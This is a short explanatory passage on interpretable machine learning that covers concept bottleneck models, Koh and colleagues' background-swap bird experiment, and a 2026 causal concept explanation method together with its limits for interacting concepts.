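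Either kind of model can be wrong. The loan classifier's income table may be wrong about self-employed people, just as a neural network may mistake a shadow for a bone spur. But anyone can read the table and dispute an entry, while they cannot see how the network inferred a bone spur from the pixels.

A model may predict a concept accurately while relying on the wrong part of the image. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting birds of each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The joint bottleneck misidentified the species in 48.2 per cent of test images, compared with 62.7 per cent for the ordinary network. But it got 6.9 per cent of the concepts wrong, up from 3.1 per cent on the original photographs, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise wing colours and beak shapes from the backgrounds.

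*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses ideas from mediation analysis to try to strengthen the guarantee during training. It pushes the effects of irrelevant concepts towards zero and requires the relevant ones to be enough to reproduce the output. It also requires the concepts' separate effects to add up to the total, which would make explanations easier to read. But this last requirement seems a poor fit for tasks where concepts interact, such as XOR, unless the designers add a concept for the combination.
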